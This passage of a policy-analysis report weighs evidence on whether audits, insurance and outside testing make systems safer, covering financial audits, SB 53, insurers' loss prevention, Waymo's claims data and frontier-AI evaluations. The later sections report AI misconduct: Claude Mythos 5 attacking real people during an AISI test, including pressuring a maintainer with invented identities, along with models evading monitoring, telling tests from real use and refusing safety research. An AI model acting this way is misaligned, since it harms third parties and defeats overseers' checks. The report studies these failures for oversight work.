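Both studies measure audit quality or investors' trust in audits, which is closer to measuring corrected faults than harm. These measures are also indirect, since an auditor that fears inspectors might issue extra warnings to protect itself. That motive would not as easily explain the fall in signs of manipulated profits.

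A firm can cheat an inspection if it learns in advance what the inspectors will examine. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission after senior staff obtained leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had the files reviewed and improved beforehand. An AI developer that learns which tests an evaluator will run could similarly prepare its system for those tests.

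This research supports inspecting AI auditors, but it can't show whether AI audits are worth having. Every company in the studies already had an auditor, so the researchers measured only the effect of adding an inspector. Inspectors can also compare a financial audit with detailed, decades-old standards, which auditors of frontier AI still lack.

### California's first year

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The duty to publish strengthened the group's case, but the group lacked the access to internal information it needed to settle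 the dispute.

Incident reports are harder to judge. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymous summary until 2027, so the public cannot yet compare the number of reports with the number of incidents known from other sources. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes serious incidents in which models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the outside organisations that evaluate models.

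The first year shows that a disclosure law can make companies publish commitments that critics then use, but it does not yet show that officials can confirm those commitments or that any developer has made a model safer because of them.

### Scope, publication and enforcement

The table compares the conditions in each case with the furthest point at which anyone has measured an effect.

| Case | Who decides what the audit covers | What becomes public | Who acts on a bad result | Furthest effect measured |
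|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Largely the employer | A summary, in any format, if the employer posts it | A city agency that waited for complaints | Compliance, and only in part |
| Digital Services Act | The law and the Commission | The report with redactions, and the platform's response | The Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of turnover | Compliance, and promises to correct faults |
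| *Gender Shades* | The researchers | Error rates for named companies on the same photographs | Customers, journalists and the companies themselves | Faults corrected on a repeat test |
| PCAOB inspections | The PCAOB | Faults found in individual audits; criticism of a firm's internal controls stays private if it fixes them within a year | The PCAOB, which can fine or bar auditors | Better audits, by indirect measures |
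| SB 53 | The law, with details left to the developer | Frameworks and risk summaries, with redactions | The attorney general | Disclosure |

Few audits appeared where companies controlled the scope and could easily avoid publication, as in New York, and the published ones could not establish whether the tools were fair. Compulsory publication has worked better in the EU, where the reports appear, but their results are difficult to compare and the best-documented changes followed the Commission's own cases. *Gender Shades* had no legal force, but it used the same test for every company and produced results that a journalist could report in one sentence.

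These five cases differ in too many ways to prove that comparability explains their different outcomes. The problems *Gender Shades* found were also easy to fix, the press covered them heavily, and the companies were large and had reputations to protect. The PCAOB, by contrast, keeps some of its criticism private and relies on the threat of publication and on its power over auditors' licences. Public comparison and strong enforcement may therefore be partial substitutes, and New York had neither.

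New York could test this fairly cheaply. Most employers rent their hiring tools from a few vendors. Every year, the city could have one laboratory run the same few thousand invented applications through each vendor's tool, and publish the named vendors' impact ratios side by side. The invented applications would have no missing data, and no employer would have to decide whether the law applied to it. The results would not show how each employer uses the tool, so they could not replace an audit of real decisions. If the city tested all the vendors in the first year but published the results for only a randomly chosen half, a second round would show whether the named vendors improved faster than the others. *Gender Shades* could not make that comparison because Amazon and Kairos had no first score.

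## What insurance claims show about inspection and safety

New York could not tell whether its audits had reduced discrimination, because nobody measured the harm. Insurers record harm that leads to claims and lose money when it rises, so they have a reason to make their clients safer and some of the records needed to check whether they have succeeded. But few studies separate insurers' effect on safety from other changes at the time.

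### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate risky conduct better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, they reasoned that once a client has paid its premium, the insurer gains from every accident avoided. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and win customers from rivals. They added that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while a government agency does not.

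Insurers try to prevent losses in many ways. For example, pollution insurers send engineers to check how clients build landfills, and car insurers often take 20% off the premium for a device that helps to recover stolen cars. These examples mostly show insurers' efforts rather than the results. There is stronger evidence of results in workers' compensation, where basing an employer's premium on its past claims appears to have improved safety, especially at larger firms.

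Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do is damage control. Insurance creates moral hazard, and the insurer's conditions may undo only part of it. Suppose the retailer's refund agent loses $20,000 a year without insurance. Once insured, the retailer takes less care and the loss grows to $30,000. The insurer then inspects the agent and gets the loss down to $24,000. The inspection saved $6,000, but the loss is still $4,000 higher than it was without insurance. A study that compares inspected clients only with other insured clients would measure the saving but not the increase.

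In a 2021 study of an American car insurer, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who agreed to let the insurer monitor their driving became about 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered, so others might respond less. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance coverage made American drivers less careful and increased traffic deaths.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why the results differ. Trout works for AIUC, although the company did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm most where companies would otherwise be careless. A start-up with $2 million in assets has little financial reason to prevent a $50 million accident, because it can lose only $2 million. An insurer that has promised to pay the full $50 million has a much stronger reason to demand safeguards.

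The insurer must also find prevention worthwhile. Inspecting a large company can pay for itself, but inspecting thousands of small clients may cost more than it saves. Trout expects specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) to put more effort into prevention than general insurers do. Clear and strict liability also matters, because an insurer can reduce claims by hiring better lawyers as well as by preventing accidents. If the client must pay regardless of fault, lawyers can do less to reduce claims, and preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

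### Boilers, reactors and anaesthesia

Boiler insurance is the classic example of insurers preventing accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. Its engineers examined boilers before the company insured them and returned regularly to look for problems such as corrosion and faulty safety valves. Many American states later accepted inspections by insurers' engineers in place of their own.

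Around 1900, hundreds of boilers exploded in the United States each year, and such explosions are now rare. Insurers probably deserve part of the credit, because their engineers could see many faults, knew how to repair them and could recommend refusing cover. But over the same period, steel boilers replaced iron ones, states passed safety laws, and mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. Owners who bought insurance may also have been more careful than those who did not. No controlled comparison appears to separate these causes.

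Nuclear insurance is a better guide to frontier AI because both industries involve a few large companies and very rare disasters. Trout and colleagues report that insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had been right to within an order of magnitude. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply, but government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so it is unclear how much the inspections or discounts contributed.

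#### The Closed Claims Project

In 1984, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington started the Closed Claims Project to learn why patients under anaesthesia were dying or suffering brain damage. Volunteer anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished malpractice claims and reconstructed what had happened in each case. A single hospital saw too few such cases to notice a pattern, but the project found several by pooling the files. According to OpenAnesthesia's *Closed claims* (2015), the main causes of brain injury were inadequate ventilation, difficulty inserting the breathing tube, and placing the tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe.

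Doctors could catch many of these problems with two monitors, one for oxygen in the blood and one for carbon dioxide in the breath. The profession made monitoring part of its standards. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

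The project can account for only part of this improvement, because the figures start in the 1970s, years before it existed. In its database of 6,894 claims for injuries between 1975 and 2000, the odds that a claim involved death or brain damage fell by about 5% a year. The spread of the two monitors from 1986 did not seem to affect this trend.

The fall from 56% to 32% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the files do not show how many patients had anaesthesia without making a claim. If 56 of 100 claims involve death or brain damage, and patients then file 75 more claims for minor injuries, the share falls to 32% (56 of 175) even though the number of deaths and brain injuries is the same.

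Evidence on anesthesia monitors is mixed. OpenAnesthesia reports that they seem to have reduced brain injuries caused by breathing problems, but that injuries caused by heart and circulation problems rose. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which blood-oxygen monitors reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Such deaths are so rare that the trials were too small to detect an effect on them.

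APSF (2001), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, reported that insurers were paying fewer claims and that the average payment had fallen after adjusting for inflation. These declines benefited insurers, whatever caused them.

Insurers of AI systems could copy the project's method, though its effect is uncertain. If 40 retailers had each lost money because an AI agent used an outdated refund policy, someone who read all 40 claim files would probably notice a pattern that no single retailer would see.

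### Cyber insurance, the nearest comparison

Cyber insurers face several of the same problems as AI insurers. The technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, many clients depend on the same suppliers, and underwriters rely heavily on questionnaires. Since cyber insurers have paid many claims, researchers can check whether questionnaire answers predict losses.

In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questions with its records of cyber incidents. Companies that used software to apply secure settings automatically were almost six times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, was associated with about 29% less risk, and only if a company used it for every important login.

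That is surprisingly little for a control that many insurers now require. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells multi-factor authentication, estimated in the same year that the control reduced the risk to an individual account by more than 99%. Both figures can be right, because a company has many accounts and an attacker who cannot steal a password may get in another way, such as through a program that nobody has updated. AI insurers should expect a similar gap between how well a filter performs in tests and how much it reduces losses from the whole system.

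False answers on questionnaires may also hide part of the benefit. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the client had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Insurers often check answers thoroughly only after a claim, so similar errors by clients who never file one can stay in the data. Forms can also neglect areas that underwriters care about. Researchers found mismatches at nine British insurers between how much underwriters valued an area of security and how much the forms covered it.

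Scans from outside the company avoid some of these problems. Marsh McLennan and Bitsight, which sells security ratings, compared scans of 365,000 organisations with incident and claims records in 2022 and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures were significantly associated with incidents. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reported that clients with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re estimated that selecting clients better could cut insurers' loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) by 16%.

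These companies all sell insurance, ratings or advice, so they benefit if security data appear useful. The associations are still plausible and good enough for setting a price, but they are weaker evidence for a client deciding what to buy. Companies that use software to apply secure settings automatically probably also have more skilled staff, so a company that bought the software just to get a discount might benefit much less.

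#### Have cyber insurers made clients safer?

Trout and colleagues argue that the best cyber insurers prevent losses. Among the 20 largest American groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of these insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They see this as a sign that careful underwriting and security advice led to fewer and smaller claims.

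A comparison of insurers' loss ratios cannot by itself establish that the insurers with the lowest ratios made their clients more secure. Some insurers will have lower loss ratios than others by luck alone. Suppose 20 equally careful insurers have an average loss ratio of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points due to chance. The best five would still average about 36%. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by raising its prices or rejecting risky clients, and neither makes a company more secure. Evidence that the same insurers did well year after year, with similar clients and prices, would be more convincing.

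Trout and colleagues also cite figures from the insurer Allianz Commercial. Cyber losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have helped, but the insured businesses may already have been more careful than others.

Many researchers doubt that cyber insurers have done much for security. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, identify market pressures that limit what insurers can achieve. When competition is strong, an insurer that requires expensive controls loses clients to one that does not. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded in 2021 that new data and technology had not yet had much effect on how cyber insurers behave, and called the changes largely symbolic.

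Insurance can even make matters worse. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransoms paid by insurers help hackers fund more attacks. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging facts about breaches. This may protect a client from lawsuits, but it also prevents other companies from learning what went wrong, whereas the Closed Claims Project helped others learn from past failures.

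Overall, cyber insurers have become better at telling safer clients from riskier ones. The evidence that they make clients safer is much weaker.

### Waymo's liability claims

Waymo's driverless taxis show what an outsider can learn about an AI system from good records of use and harm. In December 2024, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo published a comparison of liability claims for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. It covered 25.3 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving, adjusted for where people kept their cars.

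| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Some of the human-driven cars were old, so the researchers made a second comparison with recent models, many of which had automatic braking and similar aids. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

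With only two injury claims, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims is wide, about 72% to 99%, even if the human baseline is exact. Waymo's cars may also have driven different routes from ordinary drivers, and some claims arrive years after a crash. Waymo's involvement is another reason for caution, but the baseline came from an insurer that would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

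Later crash data support the same conclusion. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This percentage is lower than the earlier one for injury liability claims, but not every crash leads to a claim, so the difference does not mean that the cars have become less safe.

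The Swiss Re study is strong evidence that the self-driving cars caused fewer insured losses than human drivers. The researchers did not compare audited cars with unaudited ones, so the study provides no evidence that audits or inspections made the cars safer. An insurer could have reached the same result without knowing how the software worked.

### What is missing for general AI systems

Few other AI systems have records as good as Waymo's.

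| What a comparison needs | Waymo's cars | Refund agent | General office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of use | A mile | A refund decision | None agreed; messages, tasks and amount of text give different results |
| A human baseline | Billions of insured miles | Clerks' past decisions, if the retailer kept them | None for most tasks |
| Harm that leads to claims | Often, because a crash is hard to miss | Sometimes for large overpayments, rarely for wrongful refusals | Rarely, if nobody notices a plausible mistake |
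| A known version | Waymo controls the software | The retailer may not know when the model changes | Each client may connect different tools |

By December 2026 no insurer appears to have published how often clients claim on AI policies, or how much it has paid out compared with its premiums. The closest figures are for lawsuits. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 suits over AI in 2025, up 140% in a year, but these figures don't measure how many people used AI or what an insurer would pay. Suits can take years to resolve, and many end in private settlements. Some failures never reach a court or an insurer, because an agent can give wrong answers while appearing to work normally.

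Even an insurer with good records could need years to learn whether inspections reduce losses. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of a major loss per year, and inspects half of them. If inspection halves the risk, the insurer would expect about five claims a year from the uninspected retailers and two or three from the inspected ones. Chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the insurer would need more than nine years of data. If developers keep releasing major models about every 110 days, roughly 30 would come out in that time, and an inspection that worked at the start might no longer suit the agents in use.

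Claims rates can also mislead if insurers choose the wrong unit of use. Some insurers could measure use by the amount of text a model processes, which suppliers already record for billing. If an update made the refund agent write three times as much reasoning before each decision, claims per word would fall by two thirds with no improvement in safety, while claims per decision would stay the same. A decision is the better unit for this agent, but not for an office assistant that summarises a document for one client and transfers money for another.

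Failures that affect many clients at once also make claims data harder to interpret. Leung and colleagues list independent losses as one of six conditions for a risk to be insurable, and regard dependence on a few models as the only new insurance problem that AI creates. If a faulty update to a shared model leads 1,000 retailers to claim, the insurer has evidence about only one failure. A comparison of inspected and uninspected retailers that use the model might show no difference that day, even if inspections prevent smaller losses. Ten years without such a failure would also be weak evidence about the chance of one next year.

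Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. American insurance supervisors already collect yearly figures on cyber policies, including the loss ratios that Trout and colleagues analysed. Trout and colleagues want them to collect similar figures for AI, such as premiums, loss ratios and the number of policies, which would show whether AI insurance makes money. To learn whether inspections make agents safer, supervisors would also need to know how many decisions each agent made, which model version it used, and which safeguards somebody had checked before the loss.

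## Case reports from audits and outside tests of frontier models

Because there is no insurance claims data on frontier models, the most direct evidence on whether outside checks make them safer comes from reports of individual tests and reviews. A good report shows whether an outsider got access, whether they found a fault that the public did not know about, and whether the developer fixed it. Ideally, somebody then checks the fix, but few published cases include that check.

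### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases. One section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or habits their developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

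In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses whether the risk had been low in mid-July. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which gave them less information than even the lowest AI Assurance Level requires. They call their work "relatively lightweight".

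Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the risk report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than public evidence suggested. An insurer who had read only the public version would probably have overestimated its monitoring. METR could discover this from the unpublished pages alone, without the model's weights.

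A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities can go out of date with the next model. METR published this conclusion about 14 weeks after the date it covered, nearly the usual gap between major models.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticisms or announced any change to its monitoring in response. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could also have requested an outside review but had not done so.

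#### Deeper access and more redactions

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that six METR staff could now use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them computers and office space. It cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November METR published two reports based on a "high-access" assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automating research. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know this, because a threshold is useful only if the developer notices when a model crosses it.

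The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

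The lightweight October review had no redactions, while the deeper November assessment had many. An auditor who sees more confidential information has more to leave out, so deeper access may produce conclusions that are better founded but harder for outsiders to check. A regulator who could read the unredacted report would avoid this problem.

#### Corrections to the reports

METR has been able to check some changes Anthropic made to its documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

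METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also reviewed the corrections Anthropic then planned, and promised another review if the published text differed significantly.

METR (2026) had followed the same procedure in March with Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. The practice goes back at least to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In these cases an outsider checked what the developer changed, but the changes were to a document. Correcting a survey count, for example, makes a report more accurate but doesn't make the model safer.

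### Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring

METR has also looked for faults in working safeguards. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a four-week pilot on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

A later pilot focused on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of recent actions, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, so the system would have missed the rest even if it had worked perfectly.

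OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this claim. Repeating the attacks would probably take much less work than finding them did, so the next contract of this kind should include funding for a retest.

### Government tests in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, often before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work.

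OpenAI reported that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over a session about half the time. OpenAI said that it fixed both flaws within one business day, but only OpenAI has reported how long the repair took.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to prototypes of the safeguards and to versions of the models without them. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and training its filters further. Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of the filters that protect Claude. In response to one attack they found, it restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Because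 the testers saw several versions, they could check whether earlier repairs had worked, which METR could not do in most of its reviews.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI also compared safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from outside testing, because developers were also doing their own work on these safeguards.

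Some government tests find no fault, and those results are hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but models often refused to help with the research. Models could also tell tests from real use, so good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of how they behave outside it.

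### What OpenAI's testers agree to

The terms of a test affect what the public learns from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three types of assessment:

- **Independent evaluation:** outside teams test an ability, such as hacking or deception, with their own methods. For GPT-5, some testers used versions with fewer safeguards or read the model's reasoning text.
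- **Methodology review:** outsiders examine OpenAI's own tests and results without repeating them.
- **Expert probing:** specialists try realistic tasks and judge how much the model would help a novice.

The best-documented example is a methodology review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with downloadable weights. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so its account shows what the review changed more clearly than most other developers' accounts do.

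OpenAI argues that few outsiders have the computing resources and skills to repeat such an experiment. That is plausible, but reviewers who can't rerun a test have to trust that OpenAI showed them all the results.

Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay every tester in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but testers, like the auditors in Illinois, may still hope for another contract.

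One sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on a version the public can already use. If OpenAI repaired a fault before release, however, the tester would need permission to describe it and could not reproduce it on the public model.

OpenAI's right to approve outside testers' reports before publication can hide successful tests as well as embarrassing ones. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published work after OpenAI's review, so the right does not block all publication. But OpenAI does not say how many reports it has rejected or asked testers to change.

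### The July 2026 test that reached real people

Tests can cause harm, because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see the most it can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and deliberately leaving internet access open.

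Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

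AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. A general security monitor sent the alert because the agent had used an anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the attack only from the people it targeted.

#### What the records could show

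AISI's staff used software to search the transcripts of all the runs, and experts read through them. They could count the actions, put them in order and show that later agents had found and used accounts that an earlier one left behind. They also discovered that, in some runs, their own faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

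The transcripts did not make clear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, although the model may not have believed what AISI told it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much less they would attack outside a test.

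#### How the developer and the institute responded

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic focused on testing and said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely. By October, the company was much more critical of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's second report, calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

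Anthropic had also found incidents in its own tests, in which a mistake in an outside partner's set-up connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and the AISI incident to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that the company slowed part of its training to improve safety.

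AISI is tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each exercise in the intended way. It also said it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cybersecurity incidents, but the search missed some tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet started. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Because the first search had covered the wrong set of records, Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit records to state the population they came from.

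Experts disagreed about how far to blame AISI. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American and supported the decision to disclose the incident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Both views are reasonable, because the test revealed a danger but AISI could have run it more safely.

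When an insurer asks for attack tests on the refund agent, the tester should use a copy that cannot pay out real money or write to real customers, and somebody should watch the test as it runs. The contract should also state who pays if the test harms a third party.

### Too little time, too few people

Testers have long complained about short deadlines. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and had tried it only with simple supporting software. That month, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that some testers had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness and that automated tests had made the process more efficient, though automation does little to help outside testers devise new tests.

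Some deadlines have become longer. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents was due to last eight weeks, which is probably enough to reconstruct a few incidents. Its terms, which Anthropic published in September, allow staff to share confidential information.

There are also very few qualified auditors. If all six METR staff inside Anthropic read one transcript a minute for 40 hours a week, they would need about 12 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first-stage scan flagged. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. Outside investigators would also have to use a model, and if they used the developer's own, it might miss the same things it missed in the developer's search. Demand for auditors is growing too, since the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire some by the end of December.

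OpenAI agrees that the field needs more qualified organisations and stable funding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, as some banks host government supervisors.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with banks is badly misleading, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is the most serious problem, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties would probably disqualify some METR staff from auditing a company's accounts. They have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public, though nobody knows what it would have written without them.

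Hiring more people would not solve everything. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. This argument is convincing for claims about a model's hidden aims, but less so for the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which METR could find and OpenAI could repair without first agreeing on a theory of misalignment.

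### Why these cases do not give a rate

| Case | Access | What the outsider found | What changed | Did an outsider check the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal version of one report | Monitoring looked weaker than public evidence suggested | Nothing announced | No |
| METR on Anthropic's February report | The report and other non-public material | A weak survey and a miscounted answer | Planned corrections to the report | Yes, before publication |
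| METR on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal systems | Several ways to escape monitoring | Patches, by OpenAI's account | Not by METR |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | The product and its security | Two serious flaws | Repairs within one business day, by OpenAI's account | No published check |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes and models without safeguards | More than a dozen weaknesses | Fixes, policy changes and retrained filters | Yes, through repeated tests |
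| AISI's July 2026 incident | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and full transcripts | 17 unsanctioned actions by the model | Security changes and slower training at Anthropic | Partly; AISI tested newer models |

These cases are good evidence that outsiders find faults when they have access. In each one, they learned something the public did not know and the developer may not have known either. The cases also show that developers sometimes respond within days. But nobody has published a list of all the tests outsiders have run, so the cases cannot show how often a test finds a serious fault or how many faults testers miss.

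Even when a report gives its total number of runs, the results support an estimate only for the conditions tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%, but they were not fully independent because some agents used what others had left behind. All the agents also attempted unusually hard tasks with safeguards off, so the 21% figure doesn't show how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use.

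Selective publication makes the problem worse. Suppose outsiders run 40 tests and find serious faults in ten. If developers allow all 30 clean reports to be published but only four of the other ten, about 12% of published reports show serious faults, compared with 25% of all tests. Journalists bias the record in the opposite direction if they cover only the ten tests that found faults.

Published repair times are probably biased too. Suppose a developer repairs ten faults within a day and leaves ten others open. Testers have good reason not to describe the open ones, because attackers could use them. The public record would then show only the ten repaired faults, with an average repair time of a day or less.

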